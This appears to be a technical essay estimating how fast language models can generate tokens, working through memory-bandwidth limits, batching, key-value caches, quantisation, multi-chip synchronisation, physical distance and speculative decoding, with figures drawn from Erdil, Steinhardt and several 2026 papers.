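Erdil prefers to compare brains and machines by how much arithmetic they do per second. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations (additions or multiplications) per second. An H100 does about as many, though it draws 700 watts and the brain draws 20. A forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so the brain could do enough arithmetic to process 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. On this basis, Erdil denies that the models of 2024 thought faster than people in any meaningful sense.

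The figure for the brain is much less certain than the figure for the chip. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* covers four ways to estimate it. One starts from the brain's mechanisms, another from computers that do the same job as part of the brain, a third from physical limits, and a fourth from the amount of communication between the brain's parts.

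The method based on mechanisms gives a wide range of estimates. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and imitating one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 operations, then imitating the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. One H100 does as much arithmetic as 100 brains at the low end of that range, but it takes 100 H100s to equal one brain at the high end.

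The two figures also measure different things. The chip's figure counts operations it performs each second, while the brain's is a guess at how much arithmetic would be needed to imitate its internal workings. A program that worked differently might produce the same thoughts with much less arithmetic. Erdil replies that future software may also run GPT-4 with less computation, and people still care how much it needs today. That is a fair defence of using operations per second to compare computing requirements, but they measure throughput, so the total can be the same for one fast thinker and a thousand slow ones.

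The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The chip could therefore do the arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens per second, but its memory bandwidth limits a single stream to about 24.

### Reading the weights

Arithmetic circuits can only work on numbers that have reached them. The caches on a chip hold tens of megabytes, far too little for a large model, so the weights stay in separate memory beside the processor. Every forward pass has to bring them in again. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and then the next one takes its place. The pass can't end before the last weight arrives:

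time per token ≥ bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth

At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes about 42 milliseconds, and the model can't generate more than about 24 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

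In practice the model would not fit on this chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. An operator has to split it over at least two chips, which can read their shares at the same time but must then exchange results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a speed limit for models that do fit. Reading all 80 gigabytes once takes about 24 milliseconds, so a model that fills an H100 and uses every weight for each token can't exceed about 41 tokens per second.

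Measurements on a smaller model come close to the bound. *LLM inference speed of light*, a 2024 blog post by a programmer who wrote his own software for running language models, examines Mistral 7B, which uses about 7.1 billion weights per token, or 14.2 gigabytes at 16 bits. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, reads 1,008 gigabytes per second, so the minimum is 14.1 milliseconds per token. The programmer's software took 15.4 milliseconds, so it ran at about 90% of the theoretical speed. With 8-bit weights, the minimum was 7.0 milliseconds and the measurement was 7.8. A widely used alternative, llama.cpp, reached 82% of the theoretical speed at 16 bits.

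The bound also helps explain Erdil's earlier figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, or 200 megabytes in 100 microseconds, which is the size of a 16-bit matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. For matrices this large, a company using a single chip couldn't go much faster even by leaving most of the arithmetic circuits idle.

Patel and Singh apply the same division to a range of chips. Their ceilings, in tokens per second for a single stream, include these:

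| Chip | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 70 billion weights, 16-bit | 70 billion weights, 4-bit | 8 billion weights, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 24 | 96 | 838 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.37 | 53 | 211 | 1,843 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| Recent flagship phone | 0.077 | Does not fit | Does not fit | 19 |

These ceilings include only the time to read weights on one chip, or its equivalent in bandwidth, so a real single chip would be slower. Several chips reading in parallel could be faster. One token per second is 45 words per minute, so the 16-bit ceilings for the data-centre chips are about 1,100 to 2,600 words per minute, or 4.5 to 11 times human reading speed. For a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits, the ceilings on the same chips are 160 to 380 times human reading speed, but such a small model can do fewer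 tasks at human quality.

Faster arithmetic wouldn't raise any of these numbers. According to Patel and Singh, Nvidia increased arithmetic speed about sevenfold between the A100 and the B200, but memory bandwidth only about fourfold. The B200 therefore spends an even larger share of its time waiting for memory when it serves a single user.

### Batching

The idle circuits can work for other people. A *batch* is a group of requests that a chip processes together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. When a weight arrives, the chip uses it for the next token of every request in the batch. Erdil's 2025 paper expresses the time for one step as

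time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the number of operations per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

The two times are equal when b = pC/2B. For 16-bit weights on an H100, that is about 296 requests. The number of weights cancels out, so the result is the same for a small model and a large one. For the model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives:

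| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second in each stream | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 milliseconds | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 42 milliseconds | 24 | 2,400 |
| 296 | 42 milliseconds | 24 | 7,100 |
| 592 | 84 milliseconds | 12 | 7,100 |

Up to a batch of 296 requests, each extra user adds almost no cost and slows nobody down. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and doubling the batch halves everyone's speed without increasing total output. A company that served one user at a time would pay about 300 times as much per token as one with a full batch, without serving that user any faster. In a real service, the chips also have to exchange more data as the batch grows. Erdil finds that fast services therefore often need smaller batches than this formula gives.

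Batching also explains why language models read much faster than they write. A model has the user's whole prompt from the start, so the chip can process its tokens together and use each weight for all of them. Once the prompt is longer than a few hundred tokens, arithmetic limits the speed. Erdil expects chips to use at least half of their peak arithmetic at this stage. For the model in the table, that would be about 3,500 tokens per second, or 160,000 words per minute, nearly 700 times human reading speed. The same model can write at only about 1,100 words per minute. It could therefore be anywhere from about five to hundreds of times as fast as a person, depending on how much of the job is reading.

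### Long contexts

The *context* is all the text a model uses to produce the next token, including the prompt and everything it has written so far. For each token in the context, the system stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These make up the *key-value cache*, which is usually too big for the caches on the chip, so the chip has to read it from the same memory as the weights for every new token.

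Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 0.33 megabytes of this cache per token of context. Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 gigabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of about 128,000. At an H100's bandwidth, the longer context raises the minimum time per token from 42 milliseconds to 55, which lowers the maximum speed from 24 tokens per second to 18. A chain of thought has the same effect, because each new token lengthens the context and slightly slows the next one.

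A single user loses about a quarter of the speed this way, but a large batch loses much more. All requests share the weights, but each has its own cache, unless several begin with the same long text. At 4,000 tokens of context, the caches of 296 requests add up to nearly 400 gigabytes, almost three times the size of the weights. Reading the weights and caches takes about 160 milliseconds, so each stream falls to about 6 tokens per second instead of the 24 in the table. At 128,000 tokens, four requests are enough to make the caches larger than the weights. Similarly, Erdil finds that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, reading the caches at 100,000 tokens of context takes longer than reading the weights once the batch has more than seven requests.

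Designers have therefore tried to shrink the cache, which is used by the many units of a model called attention heads. In GPT-3, each head has its own keys and values, so a context of 128,000 tokens, far longer than GPT-3 could handle, would take 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 for the weights. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, stores a compressed version that takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 needs. Compression requires extra arithmetic, and Erdil estimates that arithmetic can become the limit for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

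### Lower precision and sparse models

Storing each weight in fewer bits leaves less data to read. At 4 bits, 70 billion weights take 35 gigabytes instead of 140, so they fit on one H100, and the maximum speed rises from 24 to 96 tokens per second. Patel and Singh consider this worth more than a new generation of hardware, since Nvidia took two generations to increase bandwidth by the same factor. Rounding the weights this coarsely could make the model worse, but they report that one method reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

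In practice the gain is smaller than fourfold. On the RTX 4090, llama.cpp took 17.1 milliseconds per token for Mistral 7B at 16 bits per weight and 6.7 milliseconds at 4.5 bits. The weights shrank by a factor of 3.6, but token generation became only 2.6 times as fast.

The gain is smaller still when a model runs on many chips, because using fewer bits per weight doesn't shorten the time the chips take to exchange results. Erdil modelled Llama 3 70B on groups of H100s, choosing a balance between speed and price to match the market. The predicted speed rose from 83 tokens per second at 16 bits to 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits. Cutting the weights to a quarter of their size made the service only about 1.5 times as fast, though it also reduced the number of chips needed from 13 to 4.

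*Mixture-of-experts* models also reduce how much must be read from memory for each token. They divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few experts per token. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. With 16-bit weights and an H100's memory bandwidth, the minimum time per token falls from 28 milliseconds to 7.7, so a single stream could reach 130 tokens per second instead of 36. The operator still needs enough memory for all 46.7 billion weights, because the next token may need different experts.

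This advantage fades as the batch grows, since different requests need different experts. If s is the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses, and tokens choose their experts at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that the chip has to read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two, so s = 4. One request requires a quarter of the experts, four requests require 68%, and sixteen require 99%. With a large batch, the chip reads nearly the whole model on every pass, but for each request it does the arithmetic for only two experts per layer. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at a batch of about 1,070 requests, instead of 296. On a busy service, a sparse model costs much less to run than a dense model of the same total size, but it is only slightly faster until the batch is very large.

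### Memory on the chip

The remaining option is faster memory. The most direct method is to put the memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits, so that data travels only a short distance. Such memory takes up a lot of space per bit, so a chip from Groq holds only 230 megabytes, but it can read about 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100. Shorter distances also save power, because fetching a number from separate memory uses hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it.

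Because each chip has so little memory, a large model needs many chips. Patel and Singh report that it takes about 576 Groq chips, in nine racks, to serve a model with 70 billion weights at roughly 300 tokens per second for each user. If the chips take turns, each working on its own layers, the weights for one token still arrive at only 80 terabytes per second. At 16 bits per weight, reading them all would take 1.75 milliseconds and limit the stream to about 570 tokens per second. Adding more chips to the chain makes room for a larger model or more users, but doesn't make a single stream faster.

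Cerebras avoids much of this division by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes of data and can read 21,000 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights would fit, and reading all the weights once would take 1.7 microseconds. If reading the weights were the only limit, the model could produce 600,000 tokens per second.

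No real system comes close to that speed. With 200 matrix multiplications in series, 1.7 microseconds would leave about 8 nanoseconds for each, less than half the time an A100 needs to fetch a number from its nearest cache. When memory bandwidth is no longer the limit, other delays still are. In the 2024 data that Erdil used, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips, even though each Groq chip had 24 times the memory bandwidth.

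## Communication: splitting one model across many chips

A single chip can read a model's weights from memory only so fast, so faster services split the weights among several chips. They divide every matrix so that all the chips work on the same layer at once instead of taking turns. The chips must then exchange results hundreds of times per token, and the time this takes limits how fast the model can run.

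### Cutting a matrix into tiles

When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input. Suppose an operator splits a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix into four tiles, each 2,048 by 2,048, and stores one on each of four chips. Two chips work on the first half of the output. One handles the first half of the input and the other handles the second half, so each computes only part of every sum. The other two chips do the same for the second half of the output. For a batch of 256 requests on A100s, the split reduces the time for the arithmetic from about 28 microseconds to about 7.

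The chips have to add up their partial results before the end of the forward pass, because the model applies functions between matrices that give wrong answers on partial sums. One common function replaces every negative number with zero. If the two parts of a sum are 5 and −3, the total is 2, which the function leaves unchanged. Applied to each part separately, the function gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. The chips therefore have to synchronise before they go on, usually with an *all-reduce*, an operation that adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total.

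Some ways of cutting the matrices need fewer all-reduces. If each chip holds all the weights for its share of the first matrix's outputs, it gets complete sums, so it can apply the function and start on the second matrix without exchanging data with the others. The chips then only need to add up the second matrix's results. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) gives two all-reduces per layer as typical, one after the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one after the feedforward step, which processes the result. On large clusters, this method gives each chip a long, thin strip of the matrix, which requires more data transfer per chip than a square tile would. Erdil therefore counts four synchronisations per layer, one for each matrix multiplication in series.

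### Trading utilisation for speed

In 2022 Steinhardt estimated how little time a forward pass could take if the operator used as many chips as would help. Suppose each chip holds a tile m numbers wide and processes a batch of b requests, with 2 bytes per number. The table shows each chip's work for one matrix multiplication, and how that work changes if both m and b shrink by a factor of k.

| Work for each chip | Amount | After shrinking m and b by k |
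|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2m²b operations | Divided by k³ |
| Reading and writing memory | 2m² + 4mb bytes | Divided by k² |
| Exchanging data with other chips | 4mb bytes | Divided by k² |

A chip can do arithmetic, access memory and communicate over the network at the same time, so it reaches full utilisation if the arithmetic takes at least as long as each of the other two. Ignoring the network, the smallest job that meets this condition has m = b = 3C/B, where C is the chip's operations per second and B is its memory bandwidth. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and reads about 2 terabytes per second, so m and b are both 468, and the multiplication takes 0.66 microseconds.

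With smaller tiles and batches, memory and network traffic limit the speed, and they take 1/k² as long as before. The arithmetic takes only 1/k³ as long, so the arithmetic circuits are busy for 1/k of each step. Cutting utilisation by a factor of k therefore cuts the time per step by a factor of k². At half the utilisation, the model should run four times as fast and each token should cost only twice as much.

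Steinhardt's estimate for a real cluster is less extreme. The network he assumes raises the ideal time for one multiplication to 1.2 microseconds. He then allows for 30% to 50% utilisation and about 1.5 microseconds of delay, which brings the time to 4 to 5 microseconds. By his count, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 80 layers, needs 160 multiplications in series, so a forward pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds. At that rate, the model would produce about 1,400 tokens per second, roughly 270 times human reading speed. A model of this kind would need at least 512 chips.

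The 20-millisecond estimate in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is 28 times as long as Steinhardt's, mainly because it allows 100 microseconds for each multiplication instead of about 4.5. One chip working efficiently would take 100 microseconds, but Steinhardt spreads each multiplication over hundreds of chips.

His figure is also optimistic because it leaves out the A100's start-up delays for each multiplication, which would roughly double the 0.7 milliseconds. He also assumes that each machine of eight chips can exchange 2 terabytes per second with the others. Erdil gives 50 gigabytes per second per chip for a cluster of the newer H100s, or 0.4 terabytes per second for eight. On a slower network, the chips need wider tiles to stay busy, which lengthens each step.

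The k² rule leaves out the fixed delay, which at these speeds is already a third of the total. Of the 4.5 microseconds, about 3 depend on the size of the tile and 1.5 are fixed. Halving utilisation would cut the 3 microseconds to 0.75 but leave the fixed delay unchanged, so the model would run twice as fast rather than four times. However low utilisation went, 160 delays of 1.5 microseconds would still add 0.24 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about 4,200 tokens per second.

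### The fastest cluster size

Companies didn't sell anything close to those speeds on Nvidia chips in 2024, although the k² rule suggests that customers could have had them for a modest extra cost. Erdil's explanation is that the synchronisation delay grows with the number of chips, until an extra chip adds more waiting time than it saves in reading time.

His simple model arranges n chips in a square grid, so each sum involves √n of them. These chips pass data around a ring. With 16 chips there are four in each ring, and each is responsible for a quarter of the output. The partial sums travel three hops around the ring, picking up a contribution at each chip. The finished quarters then travel another three hops so that every chip has all four. In general, one synchronisation takes 2(√n − 1) hops. If the batch is small enough that arithmetic isn't the limit, the time per token is

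T = 2Lrt(√n − 1) + W/(nB)

Here L is the number of layers, r the number of synchronisations per layer, t the time for one hop, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the memory bandwidth of one chip. The first term is waiting, which grows with n, and the second is reading, which shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the fastest cluster size and the shortest time per token:

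n* = (W / (LrtB))^(2/3)

T* = 3(Lrt)^(2/3) (W/B)^(1/3) − 2Lrt

These hold when n* is more than 1. Otherwise, a single chip is fastest.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and, at 16 bits, 140 gigabytes of weights. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so one chip would need 41.8 milliseconds to read all the weights (W/B). With four synchronisations per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, Lrt is 0.32 milliseconds. W/B is therefore 131 times Lrt, and 131^(2/3) is about 26.

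| Chips | Waiting (milliseconds) | Reading (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 90 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 156 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 221 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 236 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 195 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 |

The best time is 4.2 milliseconds per token, or about 240 tokens per second, which is 28 times the inner-speech rate of 380 words per minute. Adding more chips to the ring cannot improve on this. The last row somewhat understates how fast large clusters can run, because an operator with that many chips would use a faster arrangement than a ring.

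At the optimum, the chips spend more time waiting for communication than reading memory, so faster memory helps less than faster communication. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the maximum to about 310 tokens per second, while halving the hop time would raise it to about 364. Halving the number of synchronisations, as Google's PaLM models do by running the two parts of each layer in parallel, would have the same effect as halving the hop time.

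Speed also depends on the model's shape. According to the formula, doubling the number of layers in a large model doubles the time per token. Doubling the width multiplies the time by only about 1.6, even though it quadruples the number of weights.

If designers add layers in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights, as they roughly did in one well-known family of models, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's best times per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Scaling up from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude theoretical model, but Erdil warns against reading too much into it, since several effects that the theory leaves out seem to cancel out.

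### What the fuller model changes

The rest of Erdil's paper replaces the ring with a tree, which combines results in stages, so the number of stages between machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. This favours large clusters, but the fuller model also includes delays that the simple one ignores. Each all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start, and each matrix multiplication takes about 4 microseconds to launch. With 320 of each per token, these delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds. Network bandwidth is also limited, so large batches take longer to send. For a model 10,000 numbers wide and a batch of 100 requests per chip, sending the data can add 16 microseconds to every all-reduce.

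With these changes, the maximum for Llama 3 70B on H100s is 152 tokens per second, using 24 chips and 8-bit weights. The simple formula gives about 310 for 8-bit weights, so these changes roughly halve the estimate. The best cluster size is nearly the same as in the earlier example. Older V100s reach 105 tokens per second but need 102 chips.

If a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, the H100 maximum rises to 189. Erdil thinks the leading company in 2024 must have used a technique like this, because its combination of speed and price was better than his calculations allow without one.

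The fuller model keeps one pessimistic assumption, that chips can't read weights while they wait for each other. A chip could load part of the next layer into its cache during the wait. If loading and waiting overlapped perfectly, the best time per token in the simple formula would fall from 4.2 milliseconds to about 2.2 with 19 chips, and the speed would rise to about 460 tokens per second. But an H100's cache holds 50 megabytes and one layer of this model takes 1,750, so 19 chips could hold only about half a layer. The real gain would be smaller, though probably not negligible.

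### Measured synchronisation times

The best evidence on how quickly chips can synchronise comes from *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026), which used Nvidia's GB200, a more recent system than the H100. A small all-reduce across four chips took 11.0 microseconds with Nvidia's standard ring algorithm and 2.37 microseconds with the team's new software.

Much of the improvement comes from replacing the ring with a one-shot all-reduce, in which each chip sends its partial results directly to all the others and every chip does the addition itself. This takes one round, however many chips take part. The total traffic is much larger, but the messages are small when a model is generating one token at a time for a few users.

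The team also removed the barriers, points where every chip waits until all the others have signalled that they are ready. A barrier takes more than a microsecond, and many all-reduce programs use two. In one replacement, the sender packs a small flag with each piece of data to show the receiver that it has arrived. In another, the receiver fills its memory with a value that should never occur in a calculation and checks for that value to change.

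Shen and colleagues estimate that the hardware can't do an all-reduce in less than 1.4 microseconds. That is the time for one chip to fetch a number from its cache, write it to another chip's cache, and have the other chip fetch it. Their software takes about 7% longer than this minimum on two chips and about 70% longer on 64, or roughly 2.4 microseconds. Erdil's ring would need 14 microseconds on 64 chips. Within a rack, adding chips therefore adds much less delay than in his simple model, and the fastest cluster is probably larger than 26 chips. The measurements don't cover chips in different racks, where delays are usually longer.

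The new software sped up whole models less, cutting the time per token by 7% to 13% on four chips. In these tests the models handled eight requests at once, each with a context of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, the key-value caches would take up about 400 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the weights, so the chips must have spent most of each step reading memory. The communication savings would matter more with shorter contexts or more chips.

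Other measurements show that the share of time lost varies. *flash-comm* (2026) reports a typical case in which all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per step, or 11%. The paper on in-network architecture cites a result from *SiFAR* (2026) in which the share was about 30% in a system whose other software was already highly optimised. By Amdahl's law, instant communication would make the first system 1.13 times as fast and the second 1.4 times as fast.

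With large batches, chips can hide some of this delay by calculating for some requests while exchanging results for others. *SiFAR* points out that this doesn't work for the fastest services, whose very small batches leave too little arithmetic to fill the wait.

### How far better hardware could go

Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia calculated the speeds that current and future chips could reach under nearly ideal conditions in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025). Their method, LIMINAL, describes a chip by its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, and a cluster by its synchronisation delay. The time per token is the longer of the time spent on arithmetic and the time spent reading memory, plus the synchronisation delay.

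They assume three synchronisations per layer. Each takes 0.2 microseconds on a small cluster and 1.5 microseconds on one with more than 16 chips. For chips with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, one user and a context of about 4,000 tokens, they get these maximum speeds in tokens per second:

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
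| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

These speeds keep rising up to 128 chips, while Erdil's peak at a few dozen. Most of the disagreement comes from the synchronisation time. On 128 chips, Erdil's ring would take about 21 microseconds, while Davies and colleagues assume 1.5. The GB200 measurements are much closer to 1.5, at least for up to 64 chips. But for small clusters, Davies and colleagues assume 0.2 microseconds, which is well below the GB200's minimum of 1.4. Using 1.5 microseconds for small clusters too would lower the first entry in the table from 486 to about 420.

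The figures for DeepSeek-V3 look too low for a single user. The formula seems to assume that the chips read all 671 billion weights for every token, which would limit eight chips to about 50 tokens per second. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs only a small part of its weights for any one token.

The calculation is otherwise optimistic, because it assumes that data always arrives from memory on time and leaves out software delays and the details of the network. The results are therefore upper limits on speed for each kind of hardware, and a real service would be slower.

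The researchers conclude that faster memory is largely wasted unless each synchronisation takes only about 1 microsecond. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, 240 synchronisations at 1.5 microseconds each take 0.36 milliseconds, about three quarters of the time per token. Stacking memory directly on the chip could raise the bandwidth from 4 to 30 terabytes per second, but according to the formula, the model would run only 1.3 times as fast, because synchronisation would still take just as long.

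Even so, Davies and colleagues think hardware can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user. For contexts of 128,000 tokens, they expect 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second from near-future designs. These include stacked memory, memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits, and whole-wafer chips that synchronise in 0.8 microseconds. At 2,000 tokens per second, a model would produce 90,000 words per minute, about 240 times the inner-speech rate.

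They argue that 10,000 tokens per second would also require models that are smaller, use shorter contexts, or produce several tokens in parallel. At that speed, each token takes 100 microseconds. With 240 synchronisations per token, each synchronisation would have to take less than 0.42 microseconds, even if reading the weights took no time. At the GB200's minimum of 1.4 microseconds, the synchronisations alone would limit the model to about 3,000 tokens per second.

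But the claim is too strong for smaller models. If 128 chips with stacked memory could synchronise in 0.2 microseconds, the same formula would give about 15,000 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B with a short context. Nobody has shown an all-reduce that fast on so many chips. However, according to the paper, a specialised computer called Anton has passed data between neighbouring chips in 50 nanoseconds, so it may be possible. Llama 3 405B would still stay well below 10,000 tokens per second because it has more layers and nearly six times as many weights.

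### Distance and the speed of light

Shen and colleagues call their minimum of 1.4 microseconds the "speed of light", meaning the limit of the hardware. Writing a number to another chip's cache takes 0.79 microseconds, long enough for light to travel about 240 metres. Chips in the same rack are at most a few metres apart, so nearly all of that time is spent in the electronics, which engineers can still improve.

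The true limit depends on the size of the machine. Light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to travel one metre in a vacuum and about 50% longer in ordinary glass fibre. If a signal has to cross the whole machine at each of 320 synchronisations per token, a machine one metre wide can't produce more than about 930,000 tokens per second, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit falls to about 9,300 at 100 metres and about 930 at one kilometre.

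Adding chips makes a cluster wider, so even with perfect electronics, adding chips beyond some number would slow it down. Suppose H100s sit 15 centimetres apart on a square floor, and signals travel between them at the speed of light with no other delay. For the same 140 gigabytes of weights, the fastest cluster has about 6,500 chips and is 12 metres wide. It takes about 19 microseconds per token, and signals crossing the floor account for two thirds of that time. This is roughly 50,000 tokens per second, about 200 times the maximum for Erdil's ring.

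In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an AI chip engineer proposes a machine with a separate circuit for every weight and argues that it could run a million times faster than the brain. Distance would also slow this machine. A person reacts to an event in about 300 milliseconds, so the machine would have to react in 300 nanoseconds. The engineer allows 3.35 nanoseconds for a signal to cross a metre of optical fibre and divides the rest among 187 layers, which would require a clock of about 6 billion ticks per second.

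One metre is far too short for the machine described. It needs 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, enough to cover about 310 square metres, or a square nearly 18 metres wide. Even if each layer's circuits sit together in their own patch, a signal that crosses all 187 patches travels about 240 metres. Light takes 0.8 microseconds to cover that distance, nearly three times the total time allowed. Stacking the chips would shorten the path but make them harder to cool. With the chips laid flat, the machine could react at most about 370,000 times as fast as a person, even if the arithmetic took no time.

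## Serial dependence: steps that must wait for earlier steps

Better memory and communication shorten each forward pass, but a chain of thought takes thousands of passes in a row, and each one needs the token from the pass before. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, state the general rule: K tokens take K runs of the model, one after another. Therefore

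thinking time = number of serial tokens × time per token

At 100 tokens per second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. Writing half as many tokens would save as much time as doubling the serial speed.

### How many tokens models spend on hard problems

In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved. They sorted the problems into four levels of difficulty and counted the tokens each model wrote. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average token count among the four levels, and the time it would take to write that many tokens at 100 tokens per second.

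| Model | Average tokens per problem | Minutes at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20,000 to 27,000 | 3.3 to 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 27,000 to 51,000 | 4.5 to 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54,000 to 64,000 | 9.0 to 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55,000 to 64,000 | 9.1 to 10.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56,000 to 68,000 | 9.4 to 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74,000 to 84,000 | 12.3 to 14.1 |

Most models solved fewer than a tenth of the problems, so these counts mainly measure how long a model works before it returns a wrong answer, not how much reasoning the problems need. Failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on problems with known solutions, but 73,900 on the hardest unsolved ones. The researchers' simplest explanation is that models abandon each approach sooner when a problem is very hard.

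Models also write a lot when they don't need to. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models spend hundreds of tokens on questions such as what the capital of Australia is, which adds several seconds to a one-word answer. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, produce 10 to 20 times as much output. At the same serial speed, the user waits 10 to 20 times as long.

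The extra tokens improve answers, but each further gain takes more of them. The philosopher Toby Ord plotted Epoch AI's data for a set of difficult mathematics problems and found that a reasoning model's score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its output tokens. If going from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again means going to 500,000. At 100 tokens per second, the first gain takes an extra 7.5 minutes and the second another 75.

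Using fewer tokens to express the same content could save time. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests terser reasoning, larger vocabularies in which one token stands for more text, and training a model to do in a few passes what it used to write out. Gwern guesses that these changes and much more specialised hardware could cut the time for one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. The methods are sensible, but nobody has combined them, so the 10-millisecond figure is speculation.

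### Drafting and checking

Engineers can also get several tokens from one pass of the large model. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass, processing them in parallel as it would a prompt. In a small batch, the check takes hardly longer than an ordinary pass because it uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle.

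The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, then supplies the next token itself. Each pass therefore yields at least one token, even if the whole draft is rejected. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, the large model needed 9 passes to generate a 38-token sentence.

For each drafted token, the check compares the large model's probability, p, with the small model's probability, q. If p is at least as large as q, the system accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability p/q. Suppose the next word must be "cat" or "dog". The small model gives them 60% and 40%, while the large model gives them 45% and 55%. The system accepts every "dog" that the small model drafts. It accepts "cat" 75% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "dog". The output is then "cat" 45% of the time and "dog" 55% of the time, which matches the large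 model's probabilities exactly, so a poor draft slows the system down but doesn't reduce the quality of its output.

If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft is g tokens long, the average number of tokens per check is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

The 1 is the token the large model always supplies. The second drafted token counts only if both it and the first pass, which has probability a², and so on. With a = 0.8 and g = 5, a^6 is 0.26, so the average is 0.74/0.2, or about 3.7 tokens per check. Longer drafts add little, because the average can't exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5.

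In real drafts, the chance of acceptance varies, so *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses a separate probability for each position and multiplies them. An average of 0.8 is also near the top of the measured range. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives 0.53 to 0.82 for the original experiments. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average of 0.54 when a model with 1 billion weights drafts for one with 7 billion. At that rate, a five-token draft yields 2.1 tokens per check.

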